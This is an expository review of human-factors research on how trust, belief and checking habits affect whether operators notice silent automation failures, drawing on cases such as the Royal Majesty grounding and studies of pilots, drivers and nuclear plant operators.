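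A single trust score can hide the difference between trusting an alarm when it sounds and trusting it when it is silent. Suppose two alarms each go through 100 test runs, half of which contain a hazard. The first alarm sounds for all 50 hazards but also gives 20 false alarms. The second never gives a false alarm but misses 20 hazards. Both are right in 80 runs, so an operator might reasonably give them the same score. But he can safely carry on when the first alarm is silent, and should check for a hazard before acting when it sounds. With the second alarm, he should act at once when it sounds and keep looking for hazards when it doesn't.

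Some results that Patton collected fit this picture. In studies by Davenport and Bustamante and by Huegli and colleagues, people with more trust depended slightly more on a system's silence, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.20. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship, and a negative value means one measure falls as the other rises.) They were, if anything, slightly less inclined to act on its alerts, with correlations from −0.22 to −0.03. These correlations are small, and other studies in Patton's table found that people with more trust acted on alerts more often. Still, averaging the two kinds of dependence could make trust look less relevant to either than it is.

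The important question for silent failures is how far people take the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The Royal Majesty's officers mistakenly treated the position alarm's silence as evidence that the ship was on course, though they may have responded quickly whenever it sounded.

### How weak the link is across people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust ratings and dependence, which they treat as a behaviour. The average correlation between the two across people was "quite low", so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied a machine's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

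Patton's dissertation, completed the year before, reports a review of the same question. It gives the average correlation between trust and dependence as 0.15 in the results chapter and 0.13 in the discussion. A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for only about 2 per cent of the differences in dependence. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with the highest coming from a study of six participants.

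Patton's table includes three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, all slightly negative. These are compatible with the close fit of Lee's model, because a correlation across people can be near zero even if each person's use closely follows changes in their own trust. For example, two operators might both switch to manual control after every fault and return to automatic control once the machine recovers. One rates her trust at 8 in normal running and 6 after a fault, while the other gives 5 and 3. For each of them, every fall in trust coincides with a switch to manual control, but they use automatic control equally, although their levels of trust differ.

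In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found no clear link between 17 US Army aviators' trust in automation and their use of it. The aviators managed four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor even the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used it.

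The kind of task mattered much more. The aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept an on-screen prompt to switch on the automation when their workload was high.

Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap", but their evidence for one is limited. With only 17 people, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Each trial lasted about five minutes, and one questionnaire covered automation for four different tasks. The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, and they may not have had time to learn how reliable it was. If so, their attitudes could have had little effect on how they used it.

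### Asking about accuracy instead of trust

People's stated beliefs about what a system will get right seem to predict their choices better. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 240 people and a simulated AI system that helped with grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the system's outputs to fix its accuracy for each kind of task. Participants reported how accurate they thought it was and decided, case by case, whether to accept its output or act independently.

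The researchers compared changes in these beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose someone believes the system is 70 per cent accurate, as firmly as if they had seen it get 7 of 10 answers right, and then sees it get only 1 of the next 5 right. They should now count 8 right answers out of 15 and lower their estimate to about 53 per cent. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the rule requires, which in this example would leave them at about 62 per cent. They also carried beliefs from one kind of task to the next. If someone's final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, although the system's accuracy on one task was no guide to its accuracy on another.

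People's beliefs about the system's accuracy were the main predictor of whether they accepted its output. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of self-confidence. Its abstract reports that greater self-confidence reduced acceptance among people with the same beliefs about the system, but its introduction reports no effect after accounting for those beliefs.

This is better evidence that attitudes guide use than the trust ratings are, because the question and the choice concerned the same thing. But the researchers measured beliefs rather than changing them directly. A run of errors might lower both a person's estimate and their willingness to accept the next answer, without the estimate causing the change in behaviour. Asking people for an estimate may also prompt them to act consistently with it.

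### Depending less and catching more

Even if we could measure perfectly how much people depend on a system, we would not know how many of its failures they catch. Imagine that an AI system gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and that two people each accept 80. The first can tell which recommendations are wrong and accepts only the correct ones. The second chooses 80 at random, and so on average accepts 64 correct recommendations and 16 wrong ones.

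Researchers who study AI advice use the term "appropriate reliance" for telling good advice from bad and acting accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 studies that measured it through people's decisions. In 20 of them, people decided in more than one step, for instance by answering alone and then again after seeing the advice. This lets researchers see whether the advice changed a right answer or corrected a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores can't replace these measures. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and someone who doesn't trust it may still have to use it.

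An older result also counts against the assumption that trusting people miss more failures. Lee and See report that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire on their general tendency to be complacent about automation, then had them monitor a machine whose reliability stayed constant. Those with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. However, the questionnaire measured attitudes to machines in general, not what either group believed about the machine they monitored.

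### Two readings of a weak correlation

The low correlation could mean that attitudes have little effect on how people depend on machines. People may switch automation on because they are busy, because the task is tedious or because it was on when they arrived. The aviators' choices fit this reading, and so does the finding that reliability affects ratings more than use, since people may change their opinions more readily than their habits.

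It could also mean that questionnaires measure the relevant attitudes badly. Random error in either measure weakens a correlation, and a standard formula estimates by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Here reliability means how free a measure is of random error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and See mention a well-known questionnaire on trust in other people that scored 0.56 when people took it twice, seven months apart. If trust ratings and records of dependence both had a reliability of 0.56, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of about 0.27. For the true correlation to be 0.6, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.25, which would make the measures nearly useless. Random error alone is therefore unlikely to be masking a strong correlation.

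A more plausible fault in the questionnaires is that operators typically rate a whole system after using it, whereas their behaviour concerns one function at one moment. An officer might have high trust in an autopilot overall but not in shallow water with a strong cross-current, and his behaviour near a shoal will depend on what he thinks of it there. Biswas and colleagues' results favour this explanation, since answers to a narrower question predicted behaviour.

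There is also evidence that changing people's opinions of a machine can change how they use it. Lee and See describe work by Bliss and colleagues in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. Since the gossip didn't change the alarm itself, it probably worked by changing what people believed about it. Attitudes therefore seem to influence how people respond, at least to alarms. The weak correlation is better evidence against general trust questionnaires than against the influence of belief.

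An experiment could separate the two readings by changing people's beliefs about an alarm while keeping the alarm, displays and workload the same. After everyone had practised with the alarm, the researchers would tell half of them that it misses one hazard in five and the other half that it misses one in fifty. During the task, participants would complete a standard trust questionnaire and place small bets on whether the alarm's current silence was correct. The researchers would record separately how often people acted on the alarm and how often they relied on its silence.

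If the bets differed between the groups and predicted how much each person relied on the alarm's silence, while the questionnaire scores did not, the questionnaires would be a poor measure of the relevant beliefs. If the bets differed but behaviour did not, beliefs would explain little of how people depend on the alarm. Nguyen's unquestioning attitude might still explain some of it, because a person can bet against an alarm when asked and otherwise never wonder about it. If neither the bets nor behaviour differed, the instructions would have failed to change people's beliefs, and the experiment would not show whether beliefs affect dependence.

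The researchers should also include some hazards that the alarm misses and count how many of them people catch. If the group warned about frequent misses caught more, their belief about the alarm would have helped, but perhaps only by making them check the instruments behind it more often. A third group that was told nothing about misses, but had to check those instruments just as often, would show whether the extra checking was enough by itself.

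## Deciding where to look and how often to check

An operator with several jobs can't watch everything at once, and a fault that shows only on a display nobody is looking at will go unnoticed whatever anyone believes. Noticing a failure therefore depends partly on looking in the right place often enough, so extra checking could matter as much as belief. The standard models of how people divide their attention all represent how often there is something to see. The claim that people need beliefs to notice failures gains support if operators must hold their own estimate of this frequency, but loses some if well-adapted habits are enough.

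### Looking as often as things change

The human-factors researcher John Senders studied how people watch banks of dials, using a rule from communications engineering: sampling a signal 2W times a second is enough to follow it if it never completes more than W cycles a second. A pointer that swings back and forth at most once every 4 seconds needs a look every 2 seconds, and one that takes at least 20 seconds needs a look every 10. Senders found that practised observers looked more often at faster dials, roughly as the rule suggests.

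Researchers later repeated Senders's experiment with eye-tracking equipment. Participants watched six dials and pressed a key when any pointer crossed a threshold. The results closely resembled his, but how likely people were to look at a dial depended on the pointer's angle and speed, not on a fixed timetable. People also kept closer to the rule when the fast dials were in the middle of the bank than at the edges.

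The rule concerns signals that keep changing, whereas a receiver may fail once in ten years. But the same thinking applies to how fast a failure's consequences build up. The Royal Majesty was 17 miles off course after about 33 hours, so its error grew by about half a mile an hour on average. At that rate, checking the ship's position independently every two hours would have revealed the failure when the ship was about a mile off course.

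Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who has worked extensively on aviation displays, built a fuller model from four factors:

attention to a place = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value

The letters s, f, x and v are weights. Salience is how much something stands out, and effort is the work of turning or walking to look at it. Expectancy is how often it shows new information, and value is how much that information matters. Ideally, only expectancy and value would guide attention. Salience and effort help to explain why people depart from this ideal. The small lettering in the Royal Majesty's chart room was hard to notice and took effort to check, and it seldom showed anything the officers needed to act on.

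Researchers who use the model often set "expectancy" from the rate of events at each place, without asking operators what they expect. With practice, a person can come to look more often at places where events are more frequent. Researchers can therefore use the model to predict where someone will look without knowing whether that person has any belief about what they will find.

### Checking by estimate and checking by habit

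An example with invented numbers shows what difference an opinion makes. Marta and Jonas are ship's officers who have regular opportunities to compare the GPS position with Loran-C. A comparison takes 1 unit of effort and always reveals any failure. Missing a failure is as bad as spending 200 units. For simplicity, each failure clears itself before the next opportunity.

Marta estimates the chance that the GPS position is wrong. If she puts it at 0.01, skipping the comparison has an expected loss of 0.01 × 200 = 2, so she should check. If she puts it at 0.003, the expected loss is only 0.6, so she shouldn't. The break-even point is 1/200, or 0.005. Suppose she starts at 0.01, as confident in that estimate as if she had seen one failure in 100 comparisons. After another 100 comparisons without a failure, her estimate is 1 in 200. One more without a failure takes it below the break-even point,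 and she stops checking.

Jonas has no estimate. He starts with a 0.5 chance of checking at each opportunity, and every uneventful check multiplies that chance by 0.98. After 100 uneventful checks, the chance is 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07. Because he checks less and less often, he needs about 640 opportunities on average to make those 100 checks.

Both officers check less as the GPS goes on working, so watching them wouldn't reveal which one has an estimate. Now suppose a message arrives that receivers of this type have begun to fail on 2 occasions in 100. Marta's expected loss from skipping rises to 4, and she checks at the next opportunity. Jonas still checks about once in 15 opportunities. At that rate, he will take about 750 opportunities on average to catch a failure and will miss about 14 others before then. Near a shoal, where the loss from a missed failure might be 1,000, Marta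 should check even if she puts the chance of failure at 0.003. Jonas won't check more there unless he has also learned a habit for shoals.

One advantage of Jonas's method is that he still looks now and then. When Marta stops checking, she also stops collecting evidence, so she will never learn that the receiver has got worse unless someone sends a message. A more careful Marta would count the information itself as a benefit and check occasionally, even when a single check didn't seem worth the effort.

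An immediate response to a message does not prove that someone has an estimate, because training could have taught Jonas to check whenever a message mentions GPS. News that bears on reliability only indirectly would be a better test. If both officers hear that a contractor has rerouted the antenna cable, Marta can work out that the new connection might come loose, but Jonas would need a habit that already covered cables in order to respond.

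The estimate also does not have to be about the receiver. The officer with the pencilled position could make the same calculation using an estimate of how often his colleague's positions are wrong.

### When a missed failure counts as complacency

If Marta rightly skips a check at 0.003 and the GPS then fails, she will miss the failure. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki concluded from cases like this that even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures, so a missed failure is not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, researchers have to work out the best checking rate for the task and find that the operator checks less often than that.

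*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this standard to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In its model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but their efficiency improved over time. That improvement doesn't fit the idea that growing complacency explains their poor performance.

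Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) make a similar argument in economics. *Inattention to Rare Events* models people who plan for different contingencies but can process only limited information. They are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the best action in it is unrelated to the best action in normal times, and if each person gains by acting as others do. A serious autopilot failure often meets the first two conditions. An operator who has never rehearsed for one may therefore have used limited attention sensibly, at least from their own point of view. Passengers might disagree, because the figure of 200 in Marta's sum has to include their losses as well as hers.

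### Constant and changing reliability

The experiments that made complacency a research topic compared groups of people who monitored machines with different records of reliability, and did not use an optimal checking rate. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, began from a definition that NASA used to classify aviation incidents. It traces complacency to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", so it already includes a belief-like attitude.

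Twenty-four adults used a flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a moving target centred and managed fuel levels by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. When the computer detected one, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the two manual tasks.

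For half of the constant-reliability group, the computer missed 2 malfunctions in every block, and for the other half it missed 7. In the variable-reliability group, the number of misses alternated between 2 and 7 from block to block. The two groups' detection rates didn't differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80 per cent of the computer's misses, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last two blocks. The constant group's detection rate then improved, but it stayed below the variable group's.

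Neither Marta's method nor Jonas's explains this result well. Both groups faced an average of 4.5 misses a block, so they had equal reason to check. Within the constant group, people who faced 7 misses in every block should have checked more than people who faced 2, whether they were updating an estimate or catching a miss more often when they checked. Yet the two halves of the group did not differ significantly. With 24 people divided among four patterns of reliability, though, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a difference.

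The researchers had predicted that consistency would matter. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device and hardens when the device behaves the same way again. This could be a belief that the automation is good enough, or a routine of looking elsewhere. A person could also watch something more closely because its behaviour keeps changing, without any view of how reliable it is. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured only what people caught, not their beliefs.

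In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the same difference between constant and variable automation, which emerged after about 20 minutes. The difference disappeared when monitoring was a person's only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So confidence in the automation can't be enough by itself to make people miss its failures. But a defender of estimates can explain this too. An officer with nothing else to do gives up less by checking, perhaps 0.1 instead of 1. The break-even chance of failure then falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, so even someone with great confidence in the machine should keep looking.

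A computer that misses at least one malfunction in eight is far less reliable than an airline would accept, so Molloy and Parasuraman tested a single automation failure in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored, and a third did a simple visual watching task. The three-task group was worse at catching the automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control. In both the three-task and simple-task groups, more people caught a failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Because the simple task showed the same decline, time spent watching may explain as much of the decline as growing confidence in a machine does.

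More recent results are mixed. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. Participants spread their attention fairly evenly, although the way to catch the most failures was to favour the least reliable display. How well they detected failures hardly varied with reliability. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and did worse under a high workload.

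In a different simulation, each group of participants used an alarm system with a single level of reliability, between about 69 and 94 per cent. Every group did better than people who had no alarm. But people with the least reliable alarm put more effort into monitoring and did relatively worse at another task they did at the same time. These people do seem to have adjusted to their alarm. It may be easier to learn the weaknesses of one system than to remember which of several displays is the worst.

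### Finding out and being told

When nobody tells people that a system has become less reliable, they have to infer it from errors that might be due to chance. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 60 people did this while inspecting phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Participants first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. They then did 100 more and pressed a button if they judged that the aid had got worse. Its reliability started at 75 or 90 per cent, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

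Tan and colleagues fitted curves of this form:

chance of having reported a decline = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × loss))

After 100 trials, a was −0.788 and b was 0.312 for the aid that started at 75 per cent. For the aid that started at 90 per cent, they were −2.359 and 0.514. The chance of a report reaches one half when the loss equals −a/b, which is 2.5 percentage points for the 75 per cent aid and 4.6 for the 90 per cent aid. After 20 trials, the same calculation gives 18.2 and 15.7 points. Both figures are well above the largest loss in the experiment, so they show little except that people seldom reported anything so early.

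Part of the difference in thresholds arises because people using the 75 per cent aid were readier to report a decline. With that aid, the curve gives a typical participant a 31 per cent chance of reporting a decline when none has occurred, compared with 9 per cent for the 90 per cent aid. For a loss of 10 points the order reverses, with chances of 91 per cent for the 75 per cent aid and 94 per cent for the 90 per cent aid. The thresholds alone therefore do not show that experience of a better aid made people blind to its decline. Small declines were also hard to detect, even for a perfect statistician, without many trials. A fall from 90 to 85 per cent adds only 5 errors in 100 trials to an expected 10, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by 3.

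An operator who is told that the automation's reliability has declined doesn't have to wait for errors to accumulate. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, tested the effect of such information in simulated air traffic control. Instructions led participants to expect high or low reliability, and the automation then failed once. Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability. Because there was only one failure, they can't have learned from earlier ones when to look harder.

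This is better evidence for the role of attitudes than a correlation with trust ratings, because the researchers changed what people expected without changing how the machine performed. It supports the claim that an expectation about a system can help someone catch its failures, but it doesn't show that an expectation is necessary, since everyone with the automation had been given one. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, had earlier studied automation that is more likely to fail in some conditions than in others. Information about those conditions is especially useful to someone in Marta's position, because it helps her decide when to check as well as how often.

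These findings can be reconciled with the best-known review of the subject, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). In it, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Their claim that training and instructions don't help is about automation bias, in which people follow a system's output or its silence instead of other evidence. People sometimes extend the claim to complacency, which would be reasonable for general warnings. Everyone in the constant-reliability group knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, yet they missed most of what the variable group caught. A warning that a machine may fail gives people no reason to check it now rather than later. Bowden and colleagues' participants, however,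 had information about when to expect trouble, and it helped.

### Monitoring a nuclear power plant

Most of these experiments use few displays, and the researchers decide in advance what counts as a failure. Control rooms are messier. In a study published in 2000, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth and colleagues watched operators at work in two nuclear power plants with different control rooms. They found that the main difficulty was working out which abnormal indications deserved attention, rather than spotting a faint one on an otherwise quiet panel. Many indications were abnormal for harmless reasons, such as maintenance or a faulty sensor.

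The operators did this largely by using what they knew about the plant. For example, an operator who knows that a pump is out of service expects the alarms this causes and can disregard them, but would find a normal reading there suspicious. Mumaw and colleagues call this knowledge-driven monitoring, as opposed to monitoring prompted by a change on a display. Marta reasoned about the antenna cable in a similar way. A fixed scanning habit could not produce this kind of monitoring, because the combination of equipment under repair differs from one shift to the next.

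Operators also changed the control room to make monitoring easier. They adjusted alarm limits so that an alarm would go off when a value reached a point they cared about, and they left the door of a chart recorder open as a reminder to watch it. An operator needs to understand the plant to know which door to open. But an hour later, the open door can draw a glance from someone who has forgotten why it was open or never knew.

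The study describes how skilled people monitor but doesn't measure how many failures they catch, so it can't show that knowledge-driven checking works better than a good routine. It does show that much of the relevant knowledge is about pumps, valves and water levels rather than the reliability of the automation. If an operator finds a control system's fault because a tank is filling when it should be draining, they have relied mainly on beliefs about the tank.

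### How far a routine can go

Where and how often people should check a machine depends on where a failure would show, how quickly it would do harm, when it is more likely and how much it would matter. Lee and See's terms for how well trust fits a machine help show where a vague attitude goes wrong. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in a machine's capability produce only small differences in trust. It has functional specificity if it differs between the machine's parts and modes, and temporal specificity if it changes as the machine's capability changes over time. An officer might be right that the navigation equipment is good overall and still never look at the antenna signal, because he doesn't distinguish between the receiver and the autopilot in how much he trusts them.

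The watcher need not represent all of these facts. A designer can put an indicator where people already look, and a company can work out how fast a ship might drift and then require a comparison every hour. An officer who follows that rule benefits from the company's reasoning. Practice can also match how often a person looks at a display to how fast it changes, as in Senders's experiments. Checking at regular intervals is sometimes even the best policy. Researchers who modelled how a mouse should allocate its attention during a task found that, if it takes in nothing while inattentive, it does best to pay close attention at regular intervals.

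In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) propose a similar fixed procedure for experts who work with AI. They argue that people's vigilance declines just when a system becomes reliable, and that neither training nor better interfaces can repair this. They would therefore require people to make certain decisions before the work can continue. Their proposal is conceptual, and they don't test it experimentally. Their claim that nothing else can help also seems too strong, given how well people monitored when they had no competing task. But a compulsory step does solve Jonas's problem, because he doesn't become less likely to reach it each time it turns up nothing.

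A compulsory check can still direct people to the wrong information, and it won't change when the risks do unless somebody revises it. The officers on the Royal Majesty plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used only GPS positions, so plotting more faithfully would not have helped them. An hourly comparison with Loran-C, done by rote, would have shown an officer the growing error on the first afternoon, even if he had no opinion about the GPS.

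## Comparing what the system does with what was expected

An officer who compares GPS with Loran-C by rote still has to recognise that something is wrong when the two positions are a mile apart. He may recognise it because he expects them to agree, or because a written rule sets how large a gap to report. Similarly, an altimeter reading of 35,000 feet is correct in cruise but alarming ten minutes after a descent should have begun, and a pilot can't tell which it is from the number alone. The strongest argument that noticing failures takes belief-like attitudes is that a reading counts as wrong only against an expectation. But that expectation might be about the machine, or only about the ship, the road or the altitude.

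### Two models of one machine

Human-factors researchers usually treat such expectations as part of a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works and what it will do next. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann made this idea precise with a form of formal verification. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe formal verification as a way to prove mathematically that a model of a system has or lacks a desirable property. Degani and Heymann wanted to prove that a user can always tell which mode a machine is in, as far as the user's task requires.

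The analyst begins with a machine model, which lists the machine's modes and the events that move it from one to another. A second model, the user model, lists the events that the user can observe and the modes that the user thinks the machine has, based on the manual, the training and the display. The analyst also decides which modes the user needs to tell apart for the task. The two models then run side by side. Each event moves the machine model, and it also moves the user model if the user can observe the event and knows what it means. Each state of the combined model pairs the mode the machine is in with the mode the user thinks it is in. If those two modes call for different actions, the pair is an error state.

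Officers on the Royal Majesty could steer by the positioning unit's reading when it was in satellite mode, but had to check the reading against another source when it was in dead-reckoning mode. They knew of both modes, but steered by a mental picture in which the unit always showed where the ship was.

| Event | Machine's mode | Officer's model | Same action called for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship departs | Satellite | "Shows our position" | Yes |
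| Signal fails | Dead reckoning | "Shows our position" | No |
| Signal returns | Satellite | "Shows our position" | Yes |

When the signal fails, the machine changes mode, but the officer's model has only one mode. The combined model enters an error state and stays there until the signal returns.

Training can add the missing mode to the officer's model, but he also needs a signal that reaches him when the machine changes mode. Suppose he knows both modes and will switch his model to "dead reckoning" when he hears the receiver chirp. If he is out of earshot when the machine changes mode, his model stays at "satellite", which is again an error state. An analyst can find both faults, the missing mode and the missed signal, on paper before anyone builds the machine.

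The method doesn't require users to know every detail. The analyst can merge the states in which a receiver is tracking six satellites or seven, for example, because the officer would do the same in both. The method also assumes nothing about what mental models are made of. An officer could fit the user model because he has beliefs about the receiver, or because his habits happen to change when its display does. The analysis therefore predicts where users will go wrong without showing that beliefs cause their errors.

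### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

The best-known evidence that expectations matter comes from a test-track experiment in Sweden. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 106 Volvo employees to supervise a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved aside, revealing either an inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

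In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received brief instructions, and their car braked for the dummy by itself. Their attention wandered so badly that one looked away from the road for 39.6 seconds and another was asleep when the dummy appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, and the researchers tried to remove the obvious reasons a driver might hit something. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it. Another 60 took a half-hour course, where they were told that the car would not detect objects on the road. All 76 received warnings if they looked away for too long, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

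The warnings kept most drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) still hit the object. Having to hold the wheel made little difference. Of the 30 drivers who had to, 9 crashed (30 per cent), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26 per cent). The course made little difference either. Of the 60 drivers who took it, 16 crashed (27 per cent), compared with 5 of the 16 who had only read the manual (31 per cent).

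Drivers who crashed mostly said they had not acted because of what they expected the car to do. One had nearly steered but said, "I did not because I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and report that 95 per cent of those who crashed had expected the car to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.24 on average, compared with 3.84 for those who avoided the object.

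The drivers gave these ratings and explanations after the event, when "I trusted the car" may have been the easiest way to explain why they froze. A few also said they hadn't been sure of their role, or that a collision in a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous. Video recordings are better evidence of a delay. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers who crashed were generally later to look surprised, take hold of the wheel, steer and brake. But distraction could cause the same delays.

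Distraction is also harder to rule out than the study's summary suggests. The summary describes the drivers as crashing with their eyes on the object. This is true of the five who crashed in the second experiment, who all looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. But in the third, about 6 of the 16 who crashed looked away at some point in those seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who didn't crash. All the drivers also had a brief view of the object about 11 to 14 seconds before reaching it. At least ten of those who crashed were facing it then but said afterwards that they had not seen it.

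The car's failure to brake for the garbage bag was a limitation that the manufacturer had declared, not a malfunction. Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish such limitations from silent failures. These drivers had failed to apply what they had been told about the car. An earlier event in the second experiment was closer to a real failure. About 15 minutes into the drive, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing to correct it.

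### Looking at the wrong mode

The drivers only had to see an object in the road. In a cockpit, the sign of trouble may be a few letters on a display, and the pilot must also know what they mean. In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study in which they recorded where 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during an hour's flight in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic figures such as speed and altitude much more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do.

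Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe one of the problems that the researchers created. During cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode labelled VNAV ALT, in which it would not start down at the planned descent point. To descend on time, it had to be in another mode, VNAV PTH. Four of the 20 pilots made sure beforehand that it was. Of the other 16, nine looked at the letters VNAV ALT and did nothing.

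Some of the nine may not have perceived the letters. Mumaw and Billman compare such cases with an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, in which almost half of the people following one part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Expectations let people recognise some errors, but they can also contribute to this kind of blindness. A crew member who assumes that the wing flaps are extended for take-off may check them and not see that the setting is wrong.

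Other pilots may have read the letters correctly without knowing how the mode would affect the flight. Many who missed the descent were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level, which suggests gaps in their knowledge of the automation. Their surprise also shows that they eventually noticed something was wrong, because they expected the aircraft to be descending and it was not.

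### Evidence not consulted and evidence overridden

People who follow a faulty system despite contrary evidence may never have checked that evidence, or may have seen it and overridden it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They illustrate weak bias with an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the system increased errors of commission (doing something wrong because the system recommends it) by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice. This was partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the error.

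The nine pilots looked at the evidence but apparently never realised that it conflicted with the planned descent, so they don't fit either description. Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch found similar cases in laboratory experiments on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid diagnosed faults in the system and at some point got one wrong. Participants could call up the data needed to check the diagnosis, so the researchers knew what each person had viewed.

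Some of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not viewed all the relevant data, but others had viewed everything they needed and still followed the aid. The researchers suggested that some of this second group had actively discounted the data that contradicted the aid, while others had looked at it without really processing it. It is hard to tell which happened from records of what someone viewed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's similar caution that there is little evidence on whether people give contrary information too little weight or neglect what they have looked at.

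The difference matters for the belief requirement because a person needs some view of the computer to discount a gauge on the grounds that the computer probably knows better, but not to stare at the gauge without taking it in. Discounting is therefore better evidence that attitudes about a system affect whether people notice its errors.

An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, comes close to showing this directly. Participants used a stranger's past choices to judge whether that person would cooperate in a game, then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or an expert. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 44 per cent cooperated when told that an AI advised it, compared with 6 per cent in the control group. Expert advice had no significant effect. The label seems to have changed how people weighed evidence they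 had already considered.

Overriding evidence can be reasonable, however. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows when:

odds that the system is wrong, after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the system is wrong ÷ chance of it if the system is right)

Suppose an officer puts the odds that the GPS position is wrong at 1 to 1,000, and a landmark then fails to appear. Say this would happen 95 per cent of the time if the position were wrong, and 5 per cent of the time, because of haze, if it were right. The odds rise by a factor of 19, to 19 to 1,000, a probability of about 2 per cent, so it is reasonable for him to blame the haze. If a second and a third landmark also fail to appear, and haze would hide each one independently, the probability rises to about 27 per cent and then 87 per cent. A more trusting officer who started at 1 to 1,000,000 would still put the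 probability below 1 per cent after all three.

Confidence in a system thus affects how much contrary evidence a person needs before doubting it. The calculation shows how someone with moderate confidence could still miss a failure. If the officer blames the haze for each missing landmark and then forgets about it, he starts again from odds of 1 to 1,000 every time and never gets past 2 per cent. His initial confidence in the GPS was reasonable, but he would miss the failure because he didn't add up the evidence.

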